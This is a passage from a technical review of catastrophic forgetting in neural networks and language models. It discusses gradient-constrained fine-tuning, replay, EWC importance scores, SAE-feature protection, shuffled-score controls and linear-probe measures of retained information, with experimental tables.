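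A block of $r$ steps multiplies the loss by $1 + r^2a^2$, which is 1.64 here. Each later block starts from the new position and multiplies the loss by 1.64 again, so after ten blocks the loss is about 141 times its original value. Recomputing $h$ at every step removes the staleness but not the curvature, and the same 80 steps would then slightly more than double the loss. Ma and colleagues also built a version with a yes-or-no answer, in which eight permitted steps turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Both are constructed examples of what the rule permits, so the study also had to measure what happens in real training.

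### 8,192 permitted updates

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral and Qwen, each with about seven billion parameters. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen base model to save memory. The new task was to label film reviews with a code letter, A for negative and B for positive. To test the old behaviour, they used prompts that each model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, 23 for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. Mistral's prompts mostly tested whether it could follow a format, and Qwen's were almost all arithmetic.

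The constraint had four versions, which used 12 or 48 probe examples and recomputed the gradient at every update or every eighth. Each version was run with eight random seeds on both models, and all 8,192 updates met the constraint within a small numerical tolerance. Mistral still kept only 3.80 to 4.35 per cent of the old answers, compared with 3.26 per cent without the constraint. Over 23 prompts and eight seeds, that is seven or eight correct answers out of 184 instead of six. Qwen kept 100 per cent with the constraint and 99.26 per cent without it, so its runs provide almost no evidence about whether the constraint helps. The two models had different old prompts, so comparing their results does not show which architecture forgets more.

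Ma and colleagues measured the four terms on 12 further old examples. These are the Mistral averages:

| Training | Constrained term | Mismatch | Staleness | Remainder | Total change in loss | Old answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 3.26% |
| 12 probe examples, gradient reused for 8 updates | −2.10 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 3.80% |
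| 12 probe examples, fresh gradient | −0.52 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 3.80% |
| 48 probe examples, fresh gradient | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 4.35% |
| Replay | −6.74 | 0.28 | 3.74 | 1.16 | −1.56 | 98.37% |

In the second row, staleness cancelled nearly all of the reduction that the constraint achieved. Fresh gradients removed the staleness, and more probe examples reduced the mismatch, until the average loss on the 12 examples hardly changed. The model still lost almost every old answer. The decomposition therefore explains why the loss can rise under the constraint, but a flat average loss on a dozen examples does not mean that the answers survived. (The remainder also absorbs numerical errors, so it isn't a clean measure of curvature.)

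### Before or after the optimiser

These experiments constrained the final update to the weights. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using running averages of earlier gradients. A researcher can therefore constrain either the gradient that goes into Adam or the update that comes out. Constraining the update looks safer because it is the change applied to the weights.

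A second Mistral experiment, with eight new seeds and fresh gradients from 48 examples throughout, found the reverse. It also compared a single constraint on the average old loss with four separate constraints, one for each category of old behaviour:

| Training | Original 23 prompts | 120 further prompts | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
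| One constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |
| Replay | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

Applying the constraint after Adam instead of before it lowered retention on the original prompts by 58 points, averaged over the two kinds of constraint (95 per cent interval 48 to 69), and on the further prompts by 52 points. This may be because constraining the gradient also changes Adam's running averages, and so affects every later step, whereas constraining Adam's output leaves unconstrained gradients in those averages. The experiment did not isolate this effect, but it does show that satisfying the constraint on the actual step does not reliably indicate good retention, since the runs without that guarantee retained far more.

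In these experiments, replay added 228 old training examples to the 2,048 new ones. A constraint only forbids updates that appear to raise the old loss, whereas replay computes the old loss at the current weights and reduces it, which can repair damage from earlier steps. In a larger set of runs that also included a third model, OLMo, replay improved retention even though the adapter's weights moved further than under plain fine-tuning and the last layer's activations became less similar to the originals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that less movement means less forgetting.

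All the seven-billion-parameter runs trained adapters, and results for full weights could differ. An earlier set of runs on three smaller models found that replay helped under full fine-tuning as well as under LoRA and QLoRA, which offers some reassurance. The comparison of constraints before and after Adam was not repeated under full fine-tuning.

### Three tasks in sequence

The experiments so far tested behaviour that the models had before fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues also trained one Mistral adapter on three tasks in turn: sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and extracting fields from short notes into JSON, a structured text format. Each task had 512 training examples and 64 test examples. The table gives accuracy just after learning and at the end, averaged over two seeds:

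| Method | News | Sentiment | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.03 → 55.47 | 95.31 → 78.12 | −21.88 |
| EWC | 82.03 → 53.91 | 93.75 → 78.12 | −21.88 |
| CLoRA | 82.81 → 50.00 | 93.75 → 91.41 | −17.58 |
| OPLoRA | 85.94 → 74.22 | 92.97 → 70.31 | −17.19 |
| GEM, adapted to this setting | 82.03 → 68.75 | 95.31 → 77.34 | −15.62 |
| Replay | 82.03 → 81.25 | 93.75 → 92.19 | −1.17 |

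EWC and plain training had exactly the same BWT, each with a net loss of 56 correct answers out of 256. The match is partly luck, because EWC did slightly worse than plain training with one seed and slightly better with the other. Still, the EWC penalty was active throughout and made no visible difference to the average.

This is weak evidence against EWC as a method, because the researchers fixed the penalty's strength in advance instead of tuning it. *GAIN* (2026) varied that strength for EWC on a LoRA adapter in GPT-2 Large. Without the penalty, measured forgetting was 11.7 per cent. At three increasing strengths it was 3.3, −5.3 and −11.7 per cent, where negative figures mean that earlier domains improved. The gain on new domains shrank from 24.3 to 14.7 per cent over the same range. An EWC result at a single strength therefore shows only one point on the trade-off between reducing forgetting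 and learning new domains.

Ma and colleagues also applied the penalty to the two LoRA factors separately. Zheng and colleagues argue against this because each entry of the weight change depends on both factors. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, separate penalties gave a final accuracy of 86.41 per cent, 1.5 points lower than with a penalty on the product but 3.4 points higher than LoRA with no penalty. Penalising the factors separately is therefore unlikely to explain the null result on its own.

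OPLoRA is the clearest case of protection that worked numerically but did not preserve behaviour. It removes any overlap between the adapter's update and 128 chosen directions in each original weight matrix. The leakage into those directions was effectively zero, about two parts in $10^{14}$, but sentiment accuracy still fell by almost 23 points. The researchers had chosen the directions before the model learned either task, so the protection did not cover weights that the adapter acquired later.

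CLoRA, which discourages the adapter from using certain fixed random directions, has nearly the same BWT as OPLoRA but lost accuracy on news rather than sentiment. This difference is weak evidence about which task each method favours, because OPLoRA's loss on sentiment came almost entirely from one seed. With that seed, correct answers fell from 60 to 32 out of 64, while with the other they fell from 59 to 58. Replay had the smallest losses on both tasks, but two seeds and a single task order can't support a general ranking.

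### Loss, content and exact answers

For a language model, "old performance" can mean the loss, an exact-answer score or a content score. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to each piece of the correct answer, averaged over the answer and then over examples. An exact-answer score counts an output as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. A content score counts an output as correct if it contains the right answer under fixed rules, even if it also contains other text.

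Average loss can fall while accuracy gets worse, because a model normally outputs whichever option it rates highest. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on each of two questions, and after training gives it 0.99 on one and 0.45 on the other. The average loss falls from 0.51 to 0.40, but if a wrong option now has a probability of 0.55 on the second question, the model gets that question wrong. Ma and colleagues found this pattern with replay on the code-letter task. The average loss on the old validation examples did not exceed its starting value at any recorded point, yet exact accuracy on the 120 further prompts fell from 100 to 73.96 per cent. The two measures used different examples, so differences in what those examples covered probably account for some of the gap.

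Exact-match scores can also exaggerate a loss of content. One model trained with replay answered 101 + 13 with 114 preceded by a space, which fails an exact match although the arithmetic is right. When the new task was JSON extraction, replay kept 99.58 per cent of the content on one set of 60 prompts but only 82.08 per cent of the exact answers. On a second set, content also fell, to 86.25 per cent, so formatting doesn't explain all of the loss. The stopping rule affects scores too. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral scored 100 per cent on the original 23 prompts when the test cut each output off at the length of the reference answer, but zero when the model had to stop by itself.

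The choice of test can change which method scores higher. After extraction training, replay scored 94.57 per cent on the original prompts, compared with 72.83 for plain fine-tuning. On the 120 further prompts, plain fine-tuning scored 97.92 per cent and replay 75.21. These figures come from only four seeds, and the two tests differ in both prompts and scoring rule. Even so, anyone who claims that a method preserved old behaviour has to specify which prompts and which score they used.

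The form of a network's errors can help show what it lost. After plain fine-tuning on code letters, 886 of 960 outputs on the further prompts began with what looked like a code letter, including B as the answer to the sum above. The model may have forgotten how to add, or it may have learned to reply with a letter whatever the question. Both would produce the same scores, so failing at a task doesn't prove that the model lost what it had learned, just as fixed weights don't prove that behaviour survived. In the three-task sequence, by contrast, 83 of the 85 final errors on old tasks under plain training were valid but incorrect labels, so a change of output format can't explain them.

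### Collapse and recovery between measurements

Backward transfer (BWT) compares accuracy at two points in training and does not measure changes between them. With one constraint applied before Adam, Mistral finished with 97.83 per cent of the original 23 answers correct, the same as with replay. But under the constraint, its accuracy had fallen to 29.89 per cent by update 16 and was still 36.96 per cent at update 64, halfway through training. With replay, accuracy was 91.30 and 95.11 per cent at the same points.

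Performance on earlier tasks often drops temporarily when a network starts learning a new one. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested networks after every update and found that performance fell sharply at the start of each new task and then recovered, whether the networks used replay, distillation, gradient constraints or weight penalties. It named this the stability gap. Earlier studies missed it because they tested only after training on each task had finished. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the drop occurs even when the training objective is almost ideal for the old and new tasks together, so a better penalty may not remove it. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that learn from rewards, which sometimes recover only partly.

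The timing of replay can also cause a rise in loss during training that final accuracy does not show. Ma and colleagues gave Mistral the same 228 old examples in the same order, either spread evenly through training or held back until the second half. Final accuracy was 98.37 per cent with even spacing and 97.83 per cent with delayed replay, a difference of one answer in 184. The old loss never exceeded its starting value at any recorded point with even spacing, but with delayed replay it rose by an average of about 1.0 at its peak, so the probability of each correct piece of text fell to roughly a third of its former value.

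A network whose old answers collapse and then recover may have kept the old content while something else determined its answers, or it may have lost the content and rebuilt it with help from the old examples' gradients. Ma and colleagues saved the adapters at update 64, when the constrained model could give barely a third of its old answers. Measurements inside networks with those adapters could help distinguish the two explanations, but the study tested only the networks' outputs.

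## Whether protection picks the right parameters

OPLoRA kept its chosen directions almost unchanged, but the model still forgot because the researchers had chosen those directions before the model learned the tasks. A method can fail this way whenever it protects the wrong parameters. EWC and related methods use a score to choose which weights to protect, so it matters what a high score shows about a weight.

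### What the Fisher score measures

Suppose training moves the weights by a small amount $\delta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then gives the average shift in the network's predictions on old inputs as roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*+\delta}\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$$

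The first approximation holds only for small changes to the weights, and the second ignores interactions between them. The last expression is the EWC penalty with $\lambda = 1$, so EWC penalises an estimate of how far the old predictions would shift.

That estimate doesn't depend on what a weight responds to. Suppose one weight in a digit classifier responds to a smudge in the corner of each 7 and another responds to the diagonal stroke. If changing either weight slightly shifts the predicted probabilities by the same amount on the same images, both weights get the same score.

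The score also reflects only the effect of small changes. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every old image, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, so those weights score zero. A larger change could switch the unit on and alter many answers. The ranking of weights also depends partly on their scale. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the incoming weights' scores by four and multiplies the outgoing weights' scores by four. EWC's penalty for changing any of these weights by 10 per cent stays the same, but a method that froze the top-scoring 5 per cent of weights could freeze different ones.

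### Confident answers and wrong labels

The common shortcut of using the training labels makes a weight's score depend heavily on how well the network already fits each example. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, worked this out for the last layer of a classifier. The contribution of one example to the score of a weight that feeds class $k$ is

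$$(p_k - y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the raw output for that class, called a logit, and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. The label $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the first factor is at most 0.000001 for every class. The whole last layer then scores close to zero on that example, and so do earlier layers, because their gradients pass through the last one. EWC computes its scores after training, when many examples are like this. Drawing labels from the network's own predictions, as in the original definition, weakens the effect without removing it, since the factor for the correct class then averages about 0.001.

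Memory aware synapses (MAS) avoids these vanishing gradients because it uses the logits directly. Its score for a last-layer weight is proportional to the size of the logit, whatever its sign. If the logits for three classes are 4, 0 and −6, the network gives the first class a probability of 98 per cent and the third about 0.004 per cent. Yet the logit's factor in the score is 0.83 for the third class's weights and 0.55 for the first's. Moving the third logit from −6 to −5 would barely change any probability, so protecting its weights restricts new learning for almost no benefit, which Liu and Chang call redundant protection.

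Their remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit while computing the scores, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. In one test, a network learned 50 ImageNet classes and then 50 more in ten steps. Its final accuracy was 5.76 per cent with EWC, 13.72 with MAS and 58.94 with EWC-DR.

The formula suggests that the remedy won't always prevent redundant protection. The reversed probabilities still add up to 1, and in the three-class example nearly all of that total goes to the third class. Its weights then get a factor of 0.995, almost the same as those of the correct class. With many classes, each wrong class may get only a small share, and Liu and Chang did find that the scores for images of one CIFAR-100 class concentrated on that class's weights. Reversal also makes the scores much larger, so a comparison at a single $\lambda$ couldn't separate the effect of better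 selection from that of stronger protection.

An independent comparison in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) was less favourable to EWC-DR. With each method in its best configuration, EWC-DR scored 56.87 per cent on ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, and plain EWC scored 59.81 per cent. The two tied on a sequence of language tasks, and EWC-DR scored much higher on an image-segmentation benchmark, 30.80 against 9.46.

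Wiest also derived that, to a first approximation, the penalty based on the shortcut score discourages any change in the loss on each old example, even if that loss was high because the network got the example wrong. Examples with large loss gradients dominate the total importance. To measure this, Wiest trained small networks to sort 512 points into two classes after flipping 5 per cent of the labels. Averaged over 20 runs, the mislabelled points accounted for 78 per cent of the total importance.

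The scores in this experiment therefore mostly reflected which weights the mislabelled examples were sensitive to. Wiest's alternative divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output, with a small constant added for stability. This reduced the mislabelled examples' share of the scores to 5.4 per cent, about their share of the data, though the method still doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones. In a separate evaluation, the change raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.00 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.93 to 3.07) but made little difference on language tasks.

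The scores can also be noisy, because researchers often estimate them from only a few hundred examples. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (Aryal, 2026) applied EWC to twenty tasks of pixel-shuffled MNIST, using labels drawn from the network's predictions. Final accuracy was 61.7 per cent when each task's scores came from 10 examples and 83.2 per cent when they came from 1,000. With 10 examples, moving every score a quarter of the way towards the average for its group of weights raised accuracy by 19.6 points. With 1,000, the same adjustment made no clear difference. A poor result for EWC may therefore mean only that the researcher estimated the scores badly.

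### Weights that serve several concepts

Even a perfectly estimated score applies to a single weight, which may serve several unrelated concepts. Räuker and colleagues list polysemantic neurons, which respond to multiple unrelated concepts, among the hazards of interpretability because any single description of what they detect is likely to be wrong or incomplete. If a neuron helps represent both a medical term and a punctuation habit, its weights may score highly because of either one, and protecting them restricts changes to both.

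In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that this partly explains why EWC works poorly in language models. They propose protecting SAE features instead of weights. In the language model Gemma-2 9B, they broke down each neuron's output direction, the vector the neuron adds to the model's internal state when active, into SAE features. The median neuron involved between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. This fits their argument, but a random direction might also break down into hundreds of features, so the figure needs a comparison with random directions.

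They then ran two tests comparing neurons with SAE features. Both depend on the SAE's features being reasonable stand-ins for concepts, which is disputed.

### Separating the units of two tasks

In the separability test, the researchers asked whether the units relevant to one task point in different directions from those relevant to another. The procedure had four steps:

1. They took a pair of tasks, such as completing Python code and simplifying German text.
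2. For each task, they selected the top 5 per cent of SAE features by average activation on the task's data, and the top 5 per cent of neurons by Fisher score, combined over each neuron's parameters.
3. They represented every selected unit by the direction in which it writes to the model's internal state, so that features and neurons were vectors in the same space.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict which task each direction came from, and tested it on directions held out of training.

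The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen direction from one task above a randomly chosen direction from the other. Random guessing gives 0.50. The researchers tested three task pairs from each of two benchmarks. TRACE is a sequence of eight varied language tasks, and MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. SAE features scored 0.882 on TRACE and 0.866 on MedCL, while neurons scored 0.498 and 0.502.

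An AUC of 0.50 doesn't establish Ning and colleagues' conclusion that the same polysemantic neurons take part in both tasks. The classifier would have nothing to separate if the two tasks shared all their important neurons, but it would also fail if they used entirely different neurons whose output directions had no linear pattern. Counting the neurons that appear on both tasks' lists would help distinguish these cases.

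The comparison also changed two things at once, since the researchers selected features by activation and neurons by Fisher score. Activation measures what the input contains, so the features most active on German text probably include many for German words, whether or not the task needs them. A Fisher score measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and some neurons may matter for producing almost any text. The gap could therefore come from the selection rule as well as from the choice between features and neurons. The MedCL result makes it less likely that language differences alone explain the gap, because the tasks there share a field and much of their vocabulary, but they still differ in format and labels.

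A fairer test would also select neurons by activation and features by a Fisher-type score. If neurons chosen by activation were as separable as the features, polysemanticity would not explain the original gap.

### Collateral protection

The other test estimated how far protecting one task's units restricts the features of another. For task A, Ning and colleagues again took the top 5 per cent of neurons by Fisher score. The output directions of these neurons span a subspace, the set of all directions that can be built by combining them. A feature's exposure is the fraction of its direction's length that lies inside that subspace:

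$$e_i = \frac{\|P_A\,\phi_i\|}{\|\phi_i\|}, \qquad \text{collateral ratio} = \frac{\text{average } e_i \text{ for task B's features}}{\text{average } e_i \text{ for task A's features}}$$

Here $P_A$ projects a direction onto the subspace for task A. A ratio of 1 means that protecting A's neurons exposes B's features just as much as A's own, and a lower ratio means more selective protection. For SAE features, the researchers calculated the equivalent ratio from the overlap between the two tasks' top features. They covered all task pairs and three layers:

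| Benchmark | Protecting neurons | Protecting SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| MedCL | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.43 |

By this measure, protecting neurons is barely selective. A random subspace would also give a ratio close to 1, because it would contain about the same share of any two groups of features. Measuring how much the Fisher scores contribute would require repeating the calculation with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

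The design of the comparison favours SAE features over neurons. Task A's top features overlap completely with themselves, so the ratio for SAE features mainly reflects how much the two tasks' feature lists have in common. When neurons are protected, exposure is measured on a different kind of unit, so the two cannot match perfectly in this way. The test also relies on the model's geometry and does not measure how far EWC held any feature in place during training.

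Evidence from small networks suggests that weight protection can be more selective than these ratios imply. When Zenke and colleagues trained a network on pixel-shuffled MNIST without protection, the importance scores in its second hidden layer were correlated across tasks. When they protected the weights with synaptic intelligence, the scores were largely uncorrelated, which suggests that the network solved new tasks with different weights. The MNIST tasks are much simpler than those in TRACE, and a weight used for only one task may still contribute to several concepts within it.

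### Whether protecting features works better

Ning and colleagues also trained models with their method, which has a version that stores no old data. For each new task, this version marks the SAE features that the task activates and penalises the others if they drift beyond a set allowance. A further term pushes the marked features to change by at least a minimum amount. The table gives final scores averaged over all tasks, with standard deviations over three runs:

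| Model and benchmark | Unprotected | EWC | SAE method without old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TRACE | 0.379 ± 0.032 | 0.524 ± 0.016 | 0.539 ± 0.015 |
| Gemma, MedCL | 0.482 ± 0.010 | 0.477 ± 0.021 | 0.501 ± 0.023 |
| Llama, TRACE | 0.556 ± 0.015 | 0.564 ± 0.002 | 0.575 ± 0.006 |

The SAE method had a higher average than EWC in all three settings, but with Gemma on TRACE the difference was only 0.015, within one standard deviation. Scores on individual tasks in that setting differed much more, in both directions. On FOMC, which tests financial sentiment, the SAE method finished at 0.700 and EWC at 0.391. On one of the arithmetic tasks, EWC finished at 0.580 and the SAE method at 0.346. With EWC, Llama retained more of what it had learned than with the SAE method, 97.3 per cent against 93.0, but learned new tasks less well.

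The SAE method's small lead over EWC may not come from using features instead of weights, because the two methods differ in other ways. In a single run on TRACE, removing the term that pushes the new task's features to change lowered the SAE method's score from 0.538 to 0.480. That is below EWC's average of 0.524, although unprotected training also scored below its own average in that run.

The method also doesn't identify the features that earlier tasks need. It protects whatever the new task doesn't use, and it measures drift from the original pre-trained model. A second version stores 200 text sequences from each earlier task and protects every feature on those sequences, without selecting among them. It scored higher than the version without old data in all three settings, reaching 0.620 on MedCL. These results support measuring change in a model's activations, but they provide little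 evidence about whether either method picks the right things to keep.

### The trade-off across penalty strengths

According to Ning and colleagues, poor selectivity also explains why they could find no value of $\lambda$ that let EWC both retain old tasks and learn new ones well. They tried several strengths, with one run each, and compared final scores on validation data:

| $\lambda$ | Gemma, TRACE | Llama, TRACE |
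|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
| 100 | 0.554 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 | 0.498 | 0.483 |
| 3,000 | – | 0.441 |
| 10,000 | 0.360 | – |

At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the highest protection strength, Gemma kept an average of 99.1 per cent of its original score on each task, but its average score just after learning a task was 0.412, compared with 0.564 for unprotected training. At the selected value of 100, the average score just after learning was 0.584, but retention was 89.6 per cent. The near-perfect retention at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ therefore shows mainly that the model learned less.

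Poor selection would produce this trade-off, but so would almost any penalty, because a strong enough penalty stops the weights from moving. The SAE method also has a trade-off. Tightening its drift allowance from the 90th to the 80th percentile of the drift seen in unprotected training made training unstable and lowered the score from 0.538 to 0.420. Showing that importance scores pick the right weights requires comparing them with other ways of distributing the same amount of protection.

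### Shuffled and uniform scores

After task A, the researcher makes this comparison by training on task B with the true importance scores, then repeating the training with the scores shuffled within each layer as a null model. A uniform condition extends the comparison by giving every weight its layer's average score. If four weights in a layer score 10, 1, 1 and 0, shuffling might give them 1, 0, 10 and 1, while the uniform condition gives each of them 3. The layer's total is 12 in every case.

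If all three conditions retain task A equally well, the scores helped at most by dividing protection well between layers. An advantage over shuffled scores would come from which individual weights are protected most, but an advantage over uniform scores could also come from the spread between high and low scores.

Two conditions with the same total penalty may not restrain learning equally, because the effect of a penalty can depend on which weights it applies to. The researcher should therefore try several values of $\lambda$ in each condition and compare both retention and new learning. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests EWC and a uniform penalty this way, each over its own range of strengths, alongside unprotected training.

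The closest published experiment to the full control is Aryal's. It used pixel-shuffled MNIST with twenty tasks, ten random seeds and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit's score came from squared gradients accumulated during training, and all the weights entering a unit shared its score. Aryal then made the scores uniform within each hidden layer without changing the layer's total:

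| Scores in the hidden layers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 32.58% |
| Uniform within each layer | 77.85% |
| Original scores | 79.48% |
| Original scores, moved a quarter of the way to the layer average | 82.22% |

Uniform protection raised accuracy by about 45 points, and using the original scores added only 1.6 more. The original scores did better than uniform protection at all three penalty strengths, by 0.9 to 1.6 points, but the difference at the strength shown here was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In this experiment, choosing which units to protect contributed very little to the accuracy gain from EWC-style protection.

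The scores still contained useful information, since the partly averaged version beat uniform protection by 4.4 points, but the original scores apparently exaggerated the differences between units. Aryal found this by accident while testing a biologically inspired scheme that spread scores between units active at the same time. That scheme gave no significant gain, but the control, which spread scores between randomly chosen units, raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points.

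These results may not extend to other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, moving the scores a quarter of the way to the average reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points in all four combinations of method and optimiser, though none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that Fisher scores worked significantly better than equal weighting in EWC when the network was given the task's identity. However, equal weighting removes differences between layers as well as within them, as did the uniform control by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The benefit could therefore come from protecting the right layers instead of the right weights.

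A brief search of the continual learning literature found no experiment that shuffled importance scores within each layer, though one may exist.

### Shuffled masks in network pruning

PackNet uses pruning to free weights for new tasks, and pruning researchers have run a very similar check on the masks that record which weights remain. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) proposes randomly shuffling the mask within each layer and then training the network. The shuffle preserves the number of weights in each layer but discards the pruning method's choice of which ones to keep.

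For methods that prune before training, which individual weights they remove within a layer often does not matter. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) summarises the finding that the decision about each weight can be replaced by the fraction of weights to remove from each layer. In the experiments on a fully connected network in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), shuffling which weights were removed within each layer either did not reduce accuracy or reduced it only when so many weights were gone that accuracy was already collapsing. A plausible importance score can therefore beat random pruning across the whole network just because it removes a sensible fraction of the weights from each layer.

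Shuffling does more damage when the choice of weights draws on training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* also reports that, when weights were pruned by size after training, shuffling affected accuracy with far fewer weights removed. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) found that shuffling masks produced by earlier training hurt performance somewhat when done within layers and far more when done across the whole network. This suggests that the number of weights kept in each layer mattered most, but which weights were kept mattered too.

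*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) introduces a pruning method that passes the same check. Its masks consistently outperformed both masks shuffled within layers and inverted masks, which kept the lowest-ranked weights. Inversion would be easy to add to a continual learning experiment. If protecting the lowest-ranked weights preserved the old task as well as protecting the highest-ranked ones, the ranking would not show which weights matter.

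EWC computes its scores after training, so the pruning results give some reason to expect its true scores to beat shuffled ones. But the analogy is loose, because pruning deletes the weights it doesn't select and then trains the rest, whereas EWC keeps every weight and lets the low-scoring ones change. A network may compensate for a poor choice of protected weights in ways it can't for missing weights.

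## What linear probes show about retained information

When a network fails an old task, its activations may still contain the information the task needs, as in the earlier example of reordering only a layer's incoming weights. Several researchers have concluded from linear probes that networks forget much less than their outputs suggest, but this conclusion depends heavily on what they compare the probe's score with.

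### Representation forgetting

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed a way to separate a mismatched output layer from a real loss of information:

1. Just after the network learns task A, freeze it and train a new linear classifier on its activations for task A's training data. Record the classifier's accuracy on task A's test data.
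2. After the later tasks, freeze the final network and train another linear classifier from scratch on the same data.
3. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the representation forgetting.

The researchers split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and followed the first task to the end of the sequence. These are their results for a small ResNet-18, a standard image classifier:

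| Training | Own accuracy after task 1 | Own accuracy at the end | Probe accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Plain fine-tuning finished 40 points behind replay when measured by the network's own answers, but only 11 points behind when measured by a linear probe. In a shorter experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85 to 64 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe on its last block of layers fell from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent. Probes on the earliest blocks improved slightly.

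The last block had nevertheless changed a great deal. Earlier work on the same set-up measured its CKA similarity to the checkpoint at only 0.22. A probe can therefore score almost as well as before when the activations are arranged very differently, so a steady probe score is not evidence that the network kept the same features.

Davari and colleagues also tested EWC on a network that learned ImageNet, then indoor scenes, birds and flowers. With a strong penalty, EWC had the best ImageNet scores of the methods compared, both with the probe and from the network's own answers. But it reached only 42.1 per cent on scenes when it learned them, compared with 56.9 per cent for plain fine-tuning. They concluded that in many common settings, unprotected representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

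### How much the task added in the first place

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, repeated this kind of experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that a probe can do well on a task's classes before the network has trained on them, because features learned from other photographs help separate those classes. The network's output layer for that task performs at chance before training, so its accuracy can rise much more than the probe's during training and fall much more afterwards.

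They therefore measured forgetting as a share of what training on the task had added:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{end}}}{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the probe's accuracy, measured just before the task, just after it, and at the end of the sequence. Suppose a probe scores 0.73 before the task, 0.86 after it and 0.74 at the end. The 12-point loss is 14 per cent of its score just after the task, but 92 per cent of the 13 points gained during the task.

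The researchers split MiniImageNet, a set of photographs, into tasks of five classes and trained a network on 19 of them in turn. Linear probes showed that the representation lost nearly everything it had gained from a task, much as the output did, except on the first few tasks, where probe scores stayed well above the starting point.

A probe's success on earlier tasks could mean that the network kept something from those tasks, or that later tasks taught it equally useful features. To distinguish these, the researchers trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both networks on the omitted task's classes. Just after the first task, the probe scored 23.4 points higher on the network that had trained on it. By the end of the sequence, the gap was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Across the first nine tasks, the final gap was never more than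 2.3 points in that network's favor. Nearly everything the probe could read about an old task at the end was therefore also available in a network never trained on it.

This loss also affects new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the copies' combined activations, so nothing learned earlier could be forgotten. On a task that was never in the training sequence, this probe's final accuracy was 36.5 points above that of a probe on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points for the ordinary network.

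They then applied both measures to protection methods. Memory aware synapses (MAS) had lower relative forgetting than plain training, but its probe accuracy just after each task averaged only 79.2 per cent, against 86.0 for plain training, so it had less information to lose. When they left out the sixth task, the comparison did not show that MAS had kept information specific to that task. Learning without Forgetting, which uses distillation, did keep some. PackNet forgot nothing, as its design guarantees, but its features were the least useful for new classes.

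A network trained on all the data at once is a poor baseline for measuring retention, because comparing against it overstates forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, and small digits from large ones on noisy images. They then probed for odd versus even on noisy images. Combining the activations of saved copies of the network gave better accuracy than ordinary sequential training, but training on both tasks together did better still. The saved copies had lost nothing, so some of the gap between them and joint training comes from features the network never learned.

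### A claim of 76 per cent retention

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) go further than Davari and colleagues by arguing that forgetting is primarily a failure to access knowledge the network still has. They recommend repairing the output layer instead of rigidly protecting deep weights.

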